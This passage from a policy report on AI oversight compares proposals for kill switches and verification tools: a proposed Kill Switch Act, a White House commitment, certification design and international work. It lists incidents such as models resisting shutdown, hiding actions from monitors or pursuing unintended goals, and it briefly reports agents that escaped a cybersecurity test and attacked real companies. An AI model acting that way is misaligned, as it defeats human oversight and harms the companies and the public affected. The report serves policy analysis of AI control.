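The White House has chosen a looser arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it calls for stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board committee at each company to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open. The commitment took effect without having to wait for Congress, but a company that breaks it faces little penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

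### A shutdown order from Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government much more power over the companies, although they would still build the tool. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

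Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would also have to consider more limited measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one of its capabilities or switching users to an earlier version.

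The department could order a company to use these controls after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, concealing its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The department would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, then check that the company had obeyed and report to Congress.

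A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would equal roughly 15% of revenue. Some companies might pay rather than obey, although the attorney general could also take them to court.

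The bill would work poorly as a pacing tool. The department could issue an order only after an incident, not simply because AI was advancing too fast. The list of required controls covers running a model and giving people access to it, but doesn't mention training. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. It also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. It's unclear whether the July break-out at OpenAI would have counted, because the agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and then attacked real companies.

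The bill raises fewer concerns about hidden features than a kill switch inside a chip does. The company would build the controls and carry out the order, so the department wouldn't hold a secret code for stopping the model directly. The company would also get written notice and could challenge the order in public. But an attacker who broke into the company's systems might use the controls, and the company would have a motive to make them slow or incomplete. The bill requires the department to verify compliance after an order, but doesn't clearly require it to test the controls beforehand.

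The bill had not become law by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic-controlled Congress.

### Who should judge whether a tool meets the standard?

Under the Kill Switch Act, one department would write the requirements, decide whether an incident had happened, issue the order, audit the response, impose the fines and hear the first appeal. Critics of such arrangements often say that whoever sets a standard shouldn't also judge who meets it. Officials who wrote a poor requirement for a power meter would have a reason to overlook the meter's failures, because a failed test would embarrass them too. They could also write a requirement that only a favoured builder can meet, then certify that builder's product.

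Private organisations can have the same conflict. Hammond's non-profit would both set and enforce standards. In Fathom's model the government sets the broad goals, but verifiers write the technical criteria and certify companies against them. A verifier that wanted more clients could make its criteria easier to meet and truthfully report that every company had passed.

The International Organization for Standardization publishes standards but leaves certification to independent companies, and national accreditation bodies check whether those companies are competent. The work on pacing tools could be divided in a similar way. CAISI could publish the requirements, and several laboratories could test the products without being able to change the requirements for their own clients.

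Full separation has drawbacks, however. Testers often discover that a requirement is too vague or misses an obvious way to cheat, and fixing it takes longer if they have to persuade another organisation to do it. The field has roughly 50 specialists, so dividing them equally among writing requirements, building tools, attacking them and certifying them would leave about a dozen for each job. For the next few years, it may be more realistic to let people move between jobs but forbid them to judge any tool they built or wrote requirements for.

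A separate judge also needs permission to question the standard, in case the flaw is in the official text, as it was with Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The international route

An American consortium can't decide what other countries will accept, so IFP also wants national AI institutes to develop verification together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. IFP recommends that they work with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's, on common guidelines and techniques. Countries without a frontier AI company matter too, because American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute there.

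Joint work by several governments offers the best protection against one of them hiding features in the tools. It also reduces the influence of AI companies, although a government may still want to protect its own leading company. Joint work is likely to be slower, however. From 1976, government seismologists from many countries met in Geneva to design a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests. They held a large trial in 1984, and their work shaped the monitoring network in the 1996 test ban treaty. They had started without waiting for a treaty, but the final agreement still came 20 years after their first meeting.

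Britain is trying to get political support for international rules. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a separate British AI law.

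The compact is so far a negotiating aim, and the announced topics don't include a plan to build pacing tools. A commitment to independent checks could still create demand for them. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a useful place to ask what each would accept. But its members work by consensus and its declarations don't bind them, so the compact's wording could easily end up too general for engineers to work from.

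### Who would do each job?

The table compares the plans by role and gives their status in early December 2026. "Open" means the plan doesn't settle the question. Most plans leave open who would hold the keys, although that can matter more than who designs the device.

| Arrangement | Pays | Designs and builds | Attacks the design | Certifies or judges | Holds the keys | Decides on use | Status |
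|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVEC with government | Donors, companies, agencies | Companies, non-profits, government teams | Contestants and intelligence agencies | CAISI, a panel or a non-profit | Open | Open | Proposed |
| AIVEC without government | Donors and companies | Companies and non-profits | Contestants | A private panel | Open | Open | Mentioned as an option |
| DARPA and NSF programmes | Taxpayers | Universities and companies | Open | Open | Open | Open | Proposed |
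| Section 708 agreement | AI companies | Open | Open | A non-profit | Open | Companies in advance, with federal approval | Proposed |
| Licensed verifiers | Mostly AI companies | Verifiers and companies | Open | Verifiers, under state or federal supervision | Open | Open | Laws in Illinois and California |
| White House Joint Commitment | AI companies | AI companies | Open | Independent auditors | AI companies | Each company | Signed, but voluntary |
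| AI Kill Switch Act | AI companies | AI companies | Open | Homeland Security | AI companies | Homeland Security, subject to court review | Introduced in the House |
| National AI institutes | Governments | Joint teams | Joint teams | Open | Open | Governments | Network exists, verification work proposed |
| Manchester Compact | Open | Open | Open | Independent checkers | Open | Governments | Negotiating aim for 2027 |
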